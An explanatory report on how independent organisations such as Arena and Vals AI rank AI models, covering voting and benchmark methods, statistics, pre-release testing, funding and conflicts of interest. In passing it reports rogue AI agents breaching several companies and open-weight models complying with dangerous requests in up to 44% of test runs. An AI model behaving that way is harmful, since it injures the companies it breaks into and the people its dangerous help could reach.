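# Independent rankings of AI models: who tests and ranks them, and how far to trust the results

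## What a model ranking is and the two ways to make one

An AI model ranking lists models in order of how well they did on some test. Most are large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out longer jobs with software tools. Companies use rankings to choose which model to buy, investors to judge which developer is ahead, and journalists to find out whether a new release is any good. The best-known rankings come from organisations that do not make the models themselves. Two of these, Arena and Vals AI, use quite different methods. Arena, a company that grew out of a university project called Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, ranks models by the votes of people who compare their output. Its lists include Text Arena, for written answers, and Code Arena, for web applications. Vals AI, a testing company, ranks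 models by their scores on professional tasks and combines the scores into one number, the Vals Index.

### What a provider releases

A model's provider, the company or group that makes it and submits it for testing, can release it to the public in several ways. It can publish the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. It can keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Or it can build the model into an app such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* count a model as unreleased if the public can't access it in any of these ways.

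A single model name can cover several configurations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers Claude Opus 5.5 at five effort levels, from low to max. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the company's guide to the setting, higher effort makes the model more thorough but uses more tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the setting affects how many files the model reads and how much it checks its own work, as well as how long it thinks.

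Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists it at medium for web search, high on Text Arena and max on Code Arena's web-development list. A customer who chooses Opus 5.5 for its Code Arena rank and keeps the default will run it three effort levels below the one Arena ranked. Max effort is also a poor basis for choosing a model. For a sister model, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends max mainly for testing the limit of what the model can do, and otherwise only for occasional tasks where neither delay nor cost matters, because the gain over the next level down is often small.

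Providers also revise models without changing the name. Arena added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to Code Arena in September 2026, and in October added it again with a date stamp. Safeguards can also affect results. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5 was for general use. On some topics, Fable 5's users got their answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* noted that these substitutions put Fable 5 slightly below Mythos 5 on some tests.

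Sometimes the model on the list is not the one available to users. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human judges, but released a different version. Arena complained that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reprinted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025).

The timing of a test matters because a provider has more control over it before a model's release than after. Before release, outsiders can test a model only if its provider lets them. On Arena, such a model appears to voters under a code name. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, gives the result to the provider alone and takes the model down. The provider may withdraw the model partway through, and may test several variants privately before choosing one to publish. Once a test of a public model has begun, Arena will not stop it, and it publishes the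 score however it turns out. Arena calls a published score preliminary if it still rests on votes from before the release.

### Asking people, or setting an exam

One way to compare models is to let users judge their work. Arena's *How It Works* describes the process. A user types a request, such as "write a page that converts currencies", two unnamed models each produce a page, and the user picks one before seeing the models' names. This comparison is called a battle, and a list computed from many battles is a vote ranking. Users can also choose models by name and compare them side by side, but Arena's *FAQ* excludes those votes from the public rankings because knowing the brand may influence the vote.

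Users choose between two pages rather than give marks out of ten because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard, as *Chatbot Arena*, the project's founding paper, explains (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). One person might give a page seven and another might give it five, but both can say which of two pages they would rather use. A user who can't choose may call a tie or declare both pages bad.

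The vote on the currency page reflects everything the user noticed, including the layout, the list of currencies and whether the button worked, but nothing the user didn't check. If a model invents an exchange rate that turns 100 dollars into a believable number of euros, most voters won't notice. Outright failures are easier to spot, and voters do see them. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a description of Arena's contest for web pages, notes that applications with errors are still shown to the user. Even then, the vote doesn't record the user's reason, so a loss for a broken button looks the same as a loss for an ugly font.

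The other way is a benchmark, a set of tasks given to every model and scored by a fixed rule. Its author might supply a rate of 0.90 euros to the dollar, have a script type in 100 and require the page to show 90, then type in letters and require an error message. A page with bad arithmetic then loses marks every time. But an ugly page that passes both checks scores the same as a handsome one, and a page that handles forty currencies scores no higher than one that handles two, unless the author thought to test for it. Some benchmarks address this by having another AI model grade the work against a written list of criteria. This lets the test catch more, but somebody still has to write the list.

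In the documentation for its voting tool, NVIDIA sensibly recommends using votes when the quality in question is subjective and a metric when a right answer exists. This rule is hard to apply to a currency page, which has both kinds of quality, as does most work that people pay for.

The two methods also usually differ in where their questions come from. Voters bring new requests every day, while a benchmark normally has a fixed set. Chiang and colleagues treat the freshness of the questions as a separate choice, since a weekly programming contest has both new questions and right answers. Fixed questions are cheap to run, and anyone who has them can repeat the test, but they can become less useful over time through contamination and saturation. Contamination happens when the questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory rather than skill.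 Saturation happens when the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. On SvelteBench, a fixed test of web coding, 39 of the 286 listed models score 100% and are ranked 1 to 39 in alphabetical order. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, ranks 41st with 98.9%, below Reflection's Beam 1.0, which has 100%. On the much harder tasks of Vals AI's *Vals Index*, Astra scores 66.3% and Beam 41.6%.

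### Scores, ranks and what surrounds them

Both methods produce a score, but in different units. A Vals Index score is a percentage. An Arena score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single strength and uses those strengths to calculate the chance that one beats another. The scale is like the one for chess ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes that pick a winner between them. An Arena score has no pass mark or maximum, and it only shows how a model compares with the others on the list.

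A model's rank is its position when models are ordered by score, so it doesn't show how far apart the scores are. On November 21, 2026, the top five models on the Vals Index were within 1.4 percentage points of one another, from Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.06% to Claude Opus 5.5 at 68.70%. The models in 40th and 41st place were almost 12 points apart. A reader who goes by rank alone will overestimate the gap between first and fifth and underestimate the gap between 40th and 41st.

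A confidence interval is the range of scores compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. Arena shows it as a plus-or-minus figure beside each score, along with a "rank spread", the range of places the model might hold. In their paper, Chiang and colleagues included the uncertainty in the rank itself by defining a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Take three invented models with scores of 1500, 1496 and 1480, each give or take 5. The intervals of the top two overlap, so both rank first. The third model's interval ends at 1485, below both of the others, so it ranks third.

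Vals AI draws its error bars at one standard error, which is about half the width of a 95% interval, so its bars are not directly comparable with Arena's. Vals AI's *Methodology* warns that, for tests run only once, the bars leave out variation across prompts and deployment settings, as well as the randomness in a model's own output. Arena's intervals are also incomplete, because they cover only chance variation in the votes it receives. If voters as a group prefer long answers, ten times as many votes will produce a narrower interval around the same skewed score.

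A composite index is an average of several benchmark scores with chosen weights. The Vals Index, for instance, averages eight benchmarks from finance, coding, law and tax, weighted by each field's share of the US economy. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits during a test. For the currency page, the harness determines whether the model can open its page in a browser and fix a broken button before submitting it. That may matter more than which model writes the page. Vals AI runs models through its own fixed harness so that differences in score come from the model. Arena describes agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) as a model and a harness together, and Code Arena has listed GPT-5.6 Sol both by itself and inside the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

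### From academic tests to private ones

Fixed academic tests came first. HellaSwag in 2019, MMLU in 2020 and HumanEval in 2021 each gave every model the same set of questions with known answers, and this was still the prevailing method when Chiang and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024. Their alternative, Chatbot Arena, began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 from some 90,000 people by January 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper that found serious fault with it, still called it the de facto standard for comparing models. The project became a company in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Commercial evaluators with private tests appeared during the same period. *Benchmarks for Industry*, an article written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus led the field, describes Vals AI as a new company with tests in income tax, corporate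 finance and contract law. Vals AI's *About Vals* argues that openly released test sets end up in training data, which spoils their results. Vals AI sells private tests and has an interest in saying so, but Chiang and colleagues had made the same complaint about fixed tests. Private tests also have a drawback, since outsiders cannot inspect the questions. Vals AI partly addresses this by publishing sample questions for most of its private benchmarks.

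### Liked, capable or safe

People treat rankings as answers to three different questions: which model people like, which model does a given job best, and which model is safe to release. Vote rankings show which model people like, but only for the people who vote and the requests they bring. Benchmarks show which model does a job best, to the extent that their tasks resemble the job. A composite index is a worse guide to a particular job than the individual benchmarks in it. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Vals Index but scores 32.1% on its tax benchmark, where Gemini 4 Neon, third overall, scores 54.9%.

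A model can also do a job best on average without doing it dependably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) splits reliability into 12 dimensions and measures 14 models on two benchmarks. Reliability had improved only modestly over nearly two years of rapid progress in capability, a finding the researchers call tentative.

Most public rankings do not address safety, and the few that do are mostly new. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety-test results for 78 model releases. On December 1, 2026, a testing company launched an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones of the same type, so that a model can't come first by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) calls this version "just a starting point". The index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends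 more on judgement or context.

Arena followed within days with a preview covering 15 open-weight models. It picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, ran each one five times per model in an environment without internet access, and had other AI models judge whether the model had actually helped. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, 凤凰网 reports, but the rates varied widely. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. The same two models are only 2.5 points apart on the Vals Index, so a buyer who compared only capability would have seen little difference between them.

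Even a good safety ranking can't establish whether a model is safe to release. That depends on what harm people could do with it once its refusals fail, who will have access to it, and how much risk is acceptable. A ranking only puts models in order, and the safest of 15 may still be too dangerous to release. Inkling 2 Small had the best result in Arena's preview, at 3.6%, but somebody still has to decide whether that is low enough for a model whose weights can't be recalled once they are public.

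## Who tests models before release, who ranks them and who pays

A model's provider decides whether to release it. In Britain and the United States, outsiders whom the provider lets test the model first cannot delay the launch. These outsiders include the companies that publish rankings. Several of those companies also earn money from the providers they rank, so it matters who owns them and what they sell.

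### Who gets to test an unreleased model

Providers do most of the testing themselves. They can work on every version of a model for months, including versions without safeguards, which few outsiders see. They test for skill and for danger, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and usually publish results at launch in a document called a system card. The provider chooses the tests, marks them, sets the standard for passing and decides how much to publish. It can also change that standard. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which contains its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But a provider that finds something alarming can cancel the release, which no outside tester can do.

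The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, mainly tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and how easily users can get round the safeguards. Providers give it access voluntarily. The institute publishes selected results and holds back proprietary or security-sensitive ones. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release. Its reports can also come too late for early buyers. The institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024, but their joint report came out on November 19, four weeks after the release.

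In August 2024 the American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and evidently changed its name again in 2026. An Associated Press story carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so buyers no longer learn what it finds about new models.

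METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the hours a skilled person would need, and looks for signs that a model could act dangerously on its own. It has said that it takes no payment from providers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let its staff read the model's reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report and said that its other reports had not required such approval.

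Ranking companies get early access too, mostly to measure how good a model is. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the code name "summit", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vals AI can produce scores within hours of getting access. The post was published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invested in the company.

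None of these companies can delay a launch, but they can affect which model a provider launches. Zhang's (2025) company profile, *LMArena*, describes providers using private tests to pick the best of dozens of internal candidates. A ranking company may therefore have more influence than a safety institute over the model the public receives.

### The rules in force in late 2026

US testing arrangements are voluntary, and some are secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a framework in August 2026 for testing how well advanced models can hack, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. But the White House did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what counts as a worrying result or what a provider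 has agreed to do about one.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI and is the president's preferred name for it.

The companies later agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The article lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI. An outside auditor may well find things that a provider's own staff miss or would rather not write down. But auditors hired by the companies will depend on them for their next contract. Private audit results would also do little to help anyone choosing a model.

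The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on faith in institutions, without evidence that others can verify. People who rely on an unpublished testing framework have to place that kind of faith in the institution behind it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. In August 2026 the European Commission is scheduled to gain the power to order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but providers don't need its approval to release one.

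### From Berkeley project to $3.1 billion company

Arena had no commercial product for its first two years. Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 as doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley. They worked with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had already co-founded several companies, including the data firm Databricks. Volunteers, academic funds and sponsors kept the project going. Zhang recounts that the sponsors included the venture capital firms a16z and Lightspeed. Both later became shareholders.

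In April 2025 the three founders incorporated the project as Arena Intelligence Inc., with Angelopoulos as chief executive, Chiang as chief technology officer and Stoica as an adviser. The company, then called LMArena, admitted in its announcement that it had not fully worked out a business model, but it knew that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". So from the beginning, the founders saw the companies they ranked as potential customers.

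The company has since raised $450 million in three rounds.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Led by | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | just under $600 million | a16z, UC Investments | no paid product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | over $100 million |

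The first valuation is inferred from a Reuters report that the January valuation was three times the one from about eight months earlier. UC Investments manages money for the University of California, so the university where the project began owns part of the company. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists other investors in the October round, including the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell.

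Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that Arena's annualised revenue passed $100 million in June 2026, eight months, by its own count, after launching its paid service. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so Arena was taking in about $8 million a month, although it had not necessarily earned $100 million. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Angelopoulos has also acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the income is not recurring as subscription income is. A customer who is unhappy with Arena can buy less the next month.

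The October investors paid about 31 times annualised revenue, so they are presumably counting on a lot more growth. Arena has to get that growth from companies that want their models tested.

### What Arena sells

The paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025. Customers get a detailed evaluation based on Arena users' votes, a representative sample of the feedback for checking the findings, and a contractual delivery date. LMArena offered the service to model providers, software developers and businesses that use AI. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that prices depend on the volume of battles, votes and prompts, and suspects that a few large customers bring in most of the revenue. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as Arena's primary customers, and also describes private arenas where providers can test models on their own sensitive data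 without publishing the results.

The paid service gives a provider much more useful information than its rank on the public list. Suppose a provider's model is in ninth place. The list shows that eight models scored higher. A detailed paid evaluation might show that the model does well on most requests but loses badly when users ask for spreadsheets, and samples of the feedback would help the provider work out why.

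Under its policy on testing and listing models, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena also shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their providers to help improve the models. It first uses software to remove personal information. When the company announced its first funding round, Bucky Moore, a partner at Lightspeed, one of its investors, called this data "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" and said that it had become indispensable to how leading labs improve their products.

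Arena was privately testing models before it introduced its paid service. By April 2025, it had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 evaluations of public ones. Its current policy doesn't cover which private tests cost money, so readers can't tell from it whether a provider that pays nothing gets as much testing as one that pays a lot.

### Vals AI and the other operators

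Vals AI is also a private company. Its founders, Rayan Krishnan and Langston Nashold, studied computer science at Stanford. In August 2026 a16z announced that it had invested in Vals AI but didn't disclose the amount. a16z also led Arena's first funding round and took part in the latest one, so it now owns part of both companies.

Vals AI says less about its income than Arena does. Its About page gives no revenue figure and names no paying customers. The first problem the company says it wants to solve is that AI labs "lack a credible way to demonstrate continued model progress", and the page ends by inviting companies that build AI to get in touch, so providers are at least intended customers.

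Vals also has a government business. Since July 2026 it has supplied benchmarks and data to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that housed CAISI, for tests of models before and after release. Vals AI's *Independent AI evaluation for government* carries a notice that this use implies no endorsement. In November Vals joined the institute's AI consortium, which develops measurement methods. The arrangement probably gives a small government centre better tests than it could build alone. But a government result and a Vals ranking may not be independent, because a flaw in a Vals benchmark could affect both.

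Artificial Analysis, a private company founded by Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, sells subscriptions to its research and does paid private benchmarking for companies, including AI developers. The founders say that nobody can pay to appear on the public site. They also say they sometimes run tests from accounts that a provider can't trace to them, in case the provider gives known testers a better model than it gives customers. The company's early investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, went to work in 2025 for Meta, whose models Artificial Analysis ranks.

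Nonprofit evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute funded mainly by grants, has done paid work for a provider. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and got access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI said that it did not train on the problems, and Epoch held back a set to check for that.

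Scale AI has the clearest conflict of interest. It started out labelling data for AI developers, and it runs a set of rankings called SEAL. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.8 billion for 49% of the company, according to Zhang. One of Meta's competitors might distrust a SEAL ranking for that reason, even without evidence that Meta had influenced it.

ARC Prize is a nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests and sometimes scores models before release, as it did with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. Its founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, have also started an AI lab, Ndea, so they may have an interest in how other labs' models appear to perform, though it is less direct than Meta's interest in Scale.

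### The argument that payment compromises a ranking

In their post on Vals, Li and colleagues write that every market eventually needs an independent scorekeeper. Their examples are the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P, the auditors of public companies, and UL, which certifies product safety. They mean the comparison as praise, but it is an odd one, because in all three cases the company being examined normally pays the examiner.

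Credit ratings are a notorious example of the problems that can arise when the rated party pays the rater. Moody's sold its ratings to investors until the early 1970s, when it began charging borrowers instead. Borrowers could then choose whichever agency seemed likely to rate them generously. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that soon collapsed. The official American inquiry called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

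Applied to Arena, the argument has four premises:

1. A high public rank is worth a lot to a provider.
2. Providers that want a high rank are also Arena's paying customers.
3. Arena makes choices that can move a rank.
4. Outsiders can't see enough to tell whether those choices favour the customers who pay most.

If all four hold, readers have a reason to discount the ranking even though nobody has caught Arena selling a place on it.

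Arena's list influences funding, launches and publicity, according to *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, TechCrunch's notes to a podcast with two of Arena's founders. TechCrunch also asks whether it is a conflict of interest for Arena to take money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Calling the three ranked companies Arena's "backers" could mislead, because none of them is among the investors named in Arena's funding announcements. Their money is presumably payment for services. However, the two firms that led Arena's latest funding round have also invested in companies that Arena ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

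Arena can also affect the rankings by deciding how often each model appears in battles, which older models to retire and how many private tests it has room for. Under its policy, new and leading models may appear more often than others. Arena says it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting should correct for some models having more battles than others, provided the statistical model is right, but it doesn't address the private tests, where a provider with more attempts learns more.

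Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* claims only a conflict of perception, which exists even if the scoring is sound, because the same labs pay for private tests and compete on the public list. It also gives the best reason to expect Arena to be fair. Arena's business depends on people believing that the ranking can't be bought, so it could lose both its voters and its customers over a single proven case of favouritism. This is a reasonable point, but the rating agencies also had reputations to protect and still showed favouritism.

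A credit rating agency can please every borrower by giving them all top grades, but Arena can't rank every customer first. If it lifted OpenAI, it would push down Google or Anthropic, which also pay, follow the list closely and have the staff to notice something strange. The large customers therefore check one another to some extent. This doesn't protect a small provider that pays little or nothing, because if Arena tilted the list towards large customers as a group, those customers would have little reason to complain.

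When Arena launched its paid service, it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest" and to give no model preferential treatment. It also promised flexible prices for nonprofits and for makers of open-weight models. Arena's rule against stopping the test of a public model makes its promise of equal treatment somewhat more credible, because a customer can't pay to hide a bad result once the model is public.

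Arena has replied to critics of its private tests that any provider may submit as many variants as it likes, as long as there is capacity. It said that it had helped Cohere, a smaller provider, test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This counts against the claim that only the largest companies get access. But the figures predate the paid service, and a provider with more models to test and more money to spend can still make more use of private testing.

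The promise of equal treatment also doesn't cover what is probably the main advantage of paying. A customer can buy detailed feedback on what Arena's voters like, use it to train its next model, and earn a higher rank under the same rules as everyone else. Arena advertises this as a benefit because labs use the feedback to build better models. That is true if voters want what other users want, but if they have quirks, such as a preference for long answers, training on the feedback will raise a model's rank by more than it improves the model.

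Vals, which calls itself "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence", makes a different claim to independence. It complains that the companies that build models often produce or run the benchmarks too, and report the results beside cherry-picked examples. Vals is independent in the sense that it doesn't build the models it ranks. According to a16z, it also limits how many times anyone can run its private tests, which makes it harder for a provider to tune a model to the questions. The limit wouldn't stop Vals from going easy on a customer if it ever had a reason to, and readers can't judge how strong that reason would be without knowing who its customers are.

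### What an outsider can check

Arena has published some of its votes and the software that turns votes into scores. Since July 2025 it has also kept a public log of changes to its method, and it lists the models it has retired from battles. Anyone with the skill can run the software on the published votes and see whether the method works as described. In its policy, Arena makes the broader claim that this lets anyone audit the leaderboard.

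The records LMArena publishes allow only a limited audit of its rankings. In January 2026 it reported 50 million votes since its first funding round and 145,000 published battle records, or about three records for every thousand votes. Auditing those records can catch a mistake in the ranking formula, but it can't establish that Arena handled the other votes properly or chose a fair sample to publish. Outsiders can't easily check the vote totals either. In September 2025 the company reported more than 2 million votes a month, which fits the January figure only if the pace rose several-fold in the autumn. That may well have happened, since Arena was growing fast.

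Some checks also depend on the provider's honesty. Arena lists certain models shortly before their release if the provider confirms in writing that the version on Arena is the one it will sell. Arena removes the model if it finds that the two versions differ. Users can help by comparing the released model with the one they saw on Arena, though a small difference could easily go unnoticed.

Vals has released its system for running multi-step tests and the software it uses to call models. Outsiders can inspect both and use them on other tasks, but they can't reproduce a score on a private benchmark without the questions. Publishing the questions would remove that obstacle but risk contamination. An auditor bound to confidentiality could check the questions and the grading without that risk, though the value of the audit would depend partly on who paid for it.

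Arena and Vals could publish which of the providers they rank are also customers, and roughly what share of revenue each brings in. Arena could also publish how many private tests it has run for each provider. None of this would reveal test questions or voters' identities, and it would let readers compare what a provider pays with how its models rank.

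## How Text Arena collects its votes

In Text Arena's battles, Arena decides which models to pair and which votes to keep. Users decide nearly everything else, including what to ask and whether to vote.

### A battle from start to finish

Text Arena is free to use, and users can type any request, such as "write a polite email turning down a wedding invitation". Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. Chiang and colleagues let users write their own requests because they thought this would attract users and bring in the kinds of requests people make in real life.

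The user can vote at once or send another message, such as a request for a warmer tone, which both models then answer. The pair stays the same until the user votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports an average of 1.31 turns across about 242,000 battles from 2024 and 2025, so most votes follow a single exchange. A model that loses track of the conversation after twenty messages will therefore rarely lose votes for it.

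The user can vote for Model A, Model B, a tie or "both are bad". *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. Users chose Model A in 35.8% of votes and Model B in 36.7%. The other 27.5% were ties or "both are bad".

Arena reveals the models' names as soon as the user votes. The user can continue the same chat, but Arena draws two new models for the next answer and gives both of them the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model gets the earlier answer shown on its side of the screen. Arena counts every vote in a session. LMArena (2025) reported that about 70% of votes are the first in their session, but one session ran to 118 votes.

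When LMArena included the later votes, every Gemini model's score fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. The two Gemini models it examined most closely did better when they continued from another Gemini model's answer, so a model's score depends a little on which model wrote the previous answer.

### Which votes Arena keeps

Text Arena counts a vote only if the models were unnamed when the user cast it. This excludes votes cast after the models' names are revealed and votes from side-by-side comparisons, where the names are visible.

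A model's name can also leak during a battle. The early Chatbot Arena discarded any conversation that contained the name of a model or its maker. In July 2025 Arena described a stricter system, in which an AI classifier flags conversations where users try to find out which model they are talking to, for example by asking "What is your name?" Arena drops those conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. The description doesn't cover models that give their name unasked, though the old keyword filter may still catch them. Neither filter can catch a voter who recognises a model by its style.

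Arena also removes about 10% of all votes by limiting how many copies it keeps of the most common requests. Some repetition remains, at least in the data that Arena publishes. Jung and colleagues found 205 slightly different wordings of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a popular trick question for language models. They also found over 1,000 battles in which the request was just a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these, although the answers were often almost equally good. Jung and colleagues reasonably suspect that many of these choices were arbitrary, but greetings make up only around 1% of the votes, so they can't have changed the overall ranking much.

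In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. The filter is meant to catch people who vote without regard to the answers, and it may also catch some deliberate false votes. Arena also started dropping requests for pictures, which Text Arena's models can't fulfil. A month later it removed the rare battles in which both answers came from the same model. In January 2026 it rebuilt the whole process to apply the filters more consistently. The rankings barely changed, which suggests the earlier inconsistencies had done little harm.

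### Which models meet

Arena's policy requires at least one public model in every battle, so unreleased models are compared only with models whose scores are already known. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only. That still leaves a lot of room for private testing, since up to 80% of battles could include an unreleased model.

Public models usually have an equal chance of being drawn, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". That wording could cover many kinds of adjustment. In 2025 LMArena said it showed new models more often to collect votes on them quickly, and top-voted models more often to give users better comparisons. In the project's first year, Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs of models of similar strength, because telling them apart takes more votes.

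Arena also retires models from battles. It may retire a model because the public can no longer use it, because the provider has released a newer one in the same series, or because several providers offer cheaper models with higher overall scores. These are only examples in its policy, so Arena can retire models for other reasons too. Retiring models based on overall scores could remove a cheap model that is mediocre at most tasks but excellent at one, such as writing Polish poetry, before anyone noticed that strength.

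Text Arena keeps a retired model's old votes in the calculation because they help to measure how strong its opponents were. But the model gets no new votes, so its score still reflects the requests and voters from when it was active.

### Battles inside direct chats

Arena also has a direct mode, in which a user picks one model by name and chats with it. These chats used to produce no votes for the rankings. In March 2026 Arena started turning 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. After voting, the user returns to the direct chat. On May 12 Arena began counting these votes and said it would add those from March to May over the following month.

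The change gave Arena many more votes a day, which makes its confidence intervals narrower. It also changed the mix of requests. A direct battle includes the earlier conversation, and Arena found that these battles more often involve longer queries, harder prompts, coding and following instructions. A model that is good at continuing a half-finished coding task probably gained from the change without having improved.

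This may well bring the ranking closer to real use, because the user is in the middle of a task and wants a good answer. But the user didn't ask for a comparison and may want to finish it quickly. Users can skip the vote, and Arena ignores skips. Every direct battle that counts therefore has a winner, and users who find both answers useless can't record that in the ranking.

Arena found two biases in the new votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. The preference for the left is new, since the left-hand model (Model A) won slightly less often than Model B in the 2025 data. Arena didn't explain it, but users impatient to get back to work might click on the first answer.

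The company advantage resembles what LMArena had already seen with Gemini. A company's models probably write in similar styles, so one can continue another's work smoothly. The user also chose the original model, perhaps because of its style, and may prefer whichever answer sounds more like that model.

Arena corrected for both biases by adding two terms to the regression that produces the scores. One marks a direct battle, and the other marks a model from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns. The regression estimates how much each affects the votes and excludes that effect from the models' scores. This should work well if the company advantage is about the same for every provider, but the 2025 data give some reason to doubt that. Gemini models benefited from inheriting their own family's answers, while LMArena found no consistent pattern for OpenAI's models. If that is still true,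 a single average correction takes too little from Google's models and too much from OpenAI's.

### Who votes, and what they ask

Anyone can vote, and voters are not paid. Arena describes its users as a mixture of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users". In mid-2026 Angelopoulos counted more than 10 million visitors a month, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes since the start. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although many of those conversations were direct chats with nothing to vote on. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that voters choose first to use Arena and then to vote. People who do both may care more about AI than most, or they may have seen two answers that were unusually easy to tell apart.

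Caoui describes the voters as a specialised group of researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters, and their requests fit that description. In mid-2025, maths and coding made up about 17% of English-language battles, compared with 5.1% of ChatGPT conversations. Jung and colleagues classified requests from the same period differently and put about 30% under software and AI. That mix may suit a software company, but a hospital or a travel agency has more reason to be careful with the overall ranking.

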